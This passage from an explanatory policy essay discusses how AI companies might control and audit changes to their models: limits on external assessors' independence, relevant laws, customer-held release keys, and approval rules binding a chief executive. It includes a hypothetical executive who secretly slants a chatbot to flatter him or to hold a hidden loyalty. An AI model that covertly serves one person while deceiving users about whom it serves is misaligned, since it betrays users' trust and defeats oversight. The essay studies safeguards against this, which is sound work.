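OpenAI also restricts whom the assessors can talk to. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. An engineer who wants to report an improper order could hardly use that route. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

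A more useful provision in Transluce's agreement lets its staff take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, directly if necessary, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. This gives the assessors a way around OpenAI's executives. That is especially important because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which might include a version that an executive kept for himself.

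A year earlier, OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications before release, as its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained. The new terms give assessors more freedom, but Mowshowitz argues that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that, before the new terms, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

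Payment is another threat to independence. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

None of these assessors can stop a change. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, contrasts them with American bank examiners. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, said examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force changes in its management. She thought that evaluators whom a company chooses, and whose findings it can ignore, would be much like an internal compliance department. Hill acknowledged that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and that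 critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks.

An assessor without a veto could still receive the log's root hash and every notice that an approver has been removed or a control disabled. Ferris would then have to hide an override from people who don't work for him.

### What the law requires

Existing laws deal mainly with catastrophic risks, documentation and theft. None of the laws or drafts below specifies how many people must approve a change to a model's behaviour.

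| Law or text | Status in early December 2026 | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Keep documents about the model and its training up to date |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Guard against insiders and assign responsibility for serious risks |
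| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and later amended; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft in Congress, not law | Would put government evaluators inside AI companies |

The EU AI Act requires developers to document how they trained a general-purpose model, including what they designed it to optimise for, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. A company that had trained a model to favour its chief executive would have to admit it or leave it out of a legally required document. The Act doesn't require developers to say who approved the training. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, has more safeguards against insiders. For example, it calls for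 background checks on people who could read or alter unreleased weights, and for someone to give the board assurance about how the company manages risk.

A company can use SB 53, a California law, to bind its own leaders to the review. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer included its review rule in the framework, bypassing the rule would probably be illegal, at least for changes that bear on those risks. An executive could still weaken the rule, but the company would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

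SB 53 defines catastrophe narrowly. The definition includes an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and a prompt that flatters Ferris would fall far short of this. The framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification" by insiders or outsiders. The company decides what counts as authorised, so this requirement may not cover a change ordered by its most senior executive.

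SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report them. The company must update its officers and directors on the reports every quarter, but it may leave out anyone a report accuses. A good internal rule would require the company to leave that person out. The law might not protect a communications manager whom Ferris had asked to slant a prompt, because assessing catastrophic risks isn't her job.

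The SAFE AI Act would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. One Republican backs the draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Government evaluators inside a company might notice that someone had bypassed review, but only if they had the right to read the log.

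### Why a customer might ask for the log

Customers may demand evidence about changes to a model before legislators do. In 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation.

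The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority in the September appeals ruling accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

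By this reasoning, a supplier's power to change a model can count against the supplier even if it has never misused that power. The Air Force's two-person rule likewise treats the opportunity to tamper as a violation. A signed log and hardware attestation would let a customer check what had changed since the last version and which version was running. The supplier would still have its power to change the model, because its own approvers could approve a change the customer opposed.

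A customer that runs the model on its own servers could hold a release key, so that the servers load a new checkpoint or prompt only after both the customer and the developer have signed it. The customer could then refuse a change it distrusted, though it might also refuse an urgent repair. This would not have settled the original dispute over what the Pentagon could use Claude for.

A customer's approval doesn't protect the public when the customer is the one who wants a harmful change. A ministry, for example, might want a model that secretly favours the minister. This is another reason for the supplier's outside approvers to review the versions made for governments.

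### Whether anyone should be able to refuse a chief executive

The first argument against binding a chief executive to the review is that he is accountable for the company. Directors appoint him to run it and can dismiss him if he does so badly. When its chatbot insults thousands of people, customers and regulators blame him and the company, not the approvers. If the approvers can refuse his instructions, he has to answer for a product he doesn't fully control. Caputo accepts that independent safety teams would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise help deliver the benefits of AI. He noted in 2024 that American courts had been turning against independent agencies for much the same reasons.

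But companies already limit their leaders in other ways. A chief executive usually can't send a large payment alone, and few people think this stops him from running the business. Accountability also depends on knowing who gave an order, and a signed log records this. Under the four-tier scheme, Ferris could still decide most of what the chatbot does, since only fundamental changes need review by outsiders.

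Some slant may also be legitimate. Owners of newspapers and television networks have long set their outlets' political line, and Banerjee and Aarne observe that human organisations already blur the distinction between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. Approvers can ask whether the company is willing to tell users about the instruction, and shouldn't have to decide which opinions it may hold. An owner who wants a conservative or progressive chatbot can say so publicly, but an instruction to secretly protect the owner works only if users don't know about it.

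Another objection is that approvers would gain power without a mandate. Neither the public nor the shareholders elected Larkfield's four employee approvers, and any two of them could block every fundamental change. But they could only refuse changes, not write a prompt themselves and impose it. Larkfield could also let a majority of its directors overrule a refusal in a signed decision, which would leave the final word with the people already legally responsible for the company. This works only if Ferris doesn't control the board.

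Refusing a change can also do harm, because the existing text stays in force. Suppose two of the four approvers helped write Larkfield's model specification and share its authors' views on a disputed moral question. By refusing changes, they could keep those views in the document for years, even if most of their colleagues and most users had come to disagree. Fixed terms and approvers from different departments would help. Larkfield could also make disputed passages expire after two years unless a full quorum renews them, so that they could no longer keep their text just by blocking changes. The quorum should choose the replacement text when it first adopts a passage, so that expiry doesn't leave a gap.

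A milder rule would let the chief executive overrule the approvers, but only openly. British ministers have long worked under a rule like this. The senior official in a department answers to Parliament for its spending, and can ask for a written direction if a minister's plan seems improper or a poor use of money. If the minister gives the direction, the official must carry out the plan, but the minister takes responsibility for it. The auditors receive the direction, and the department normally publishes it.

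In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, asked for a direction before paying £3 million to the charity Kids Company. Two ministers told him to pay, and the charity closed that August. The procedure didn't prevent the payment, but it made clear that the ministers had decided to make it.

An AI company could choose between several versions of such a rule:

| If the approvers refuse and the executive insists | What follows | Main weakness |
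|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | He signs the order and gives his reasons, and the change goes ahead | A leader who is proud of the order won't mind |
| Disclosure and delay | The same, after 14 days in which directors can intervene | It fails if the directors are loyal to him |
| Decision by the board | The change goes ahead only if a majority of directors sign | It fails if he controls the board |
| Veto | The change doesn't go ahead | It can entrench the approvers' views |

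Disclosure with a delay seems enough for most serious changes, because it preserves the executive's authority and removes only their anonymity. Fundamental changes justify a decision by the board, or a veto where one person controls the board. A company should let nobody, including its directors, approve a secret loyalty in a model, because running a business doesn't require the authority to deceive users about whom the model serves.

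The order has to reach people outside the company promptly, or the only record of it will be in Ferris's own files. Larkfield could send it to the board and the outside approvers at once and publish it within 30 days, with any dangerous details removed.

Disclosure does little to restrain a leader who is open about his wishes, as Musk was about Grok. It would restrain Ferris much more, because he would have to put his name on a sentence that he had wanted people to think came from the communications department.
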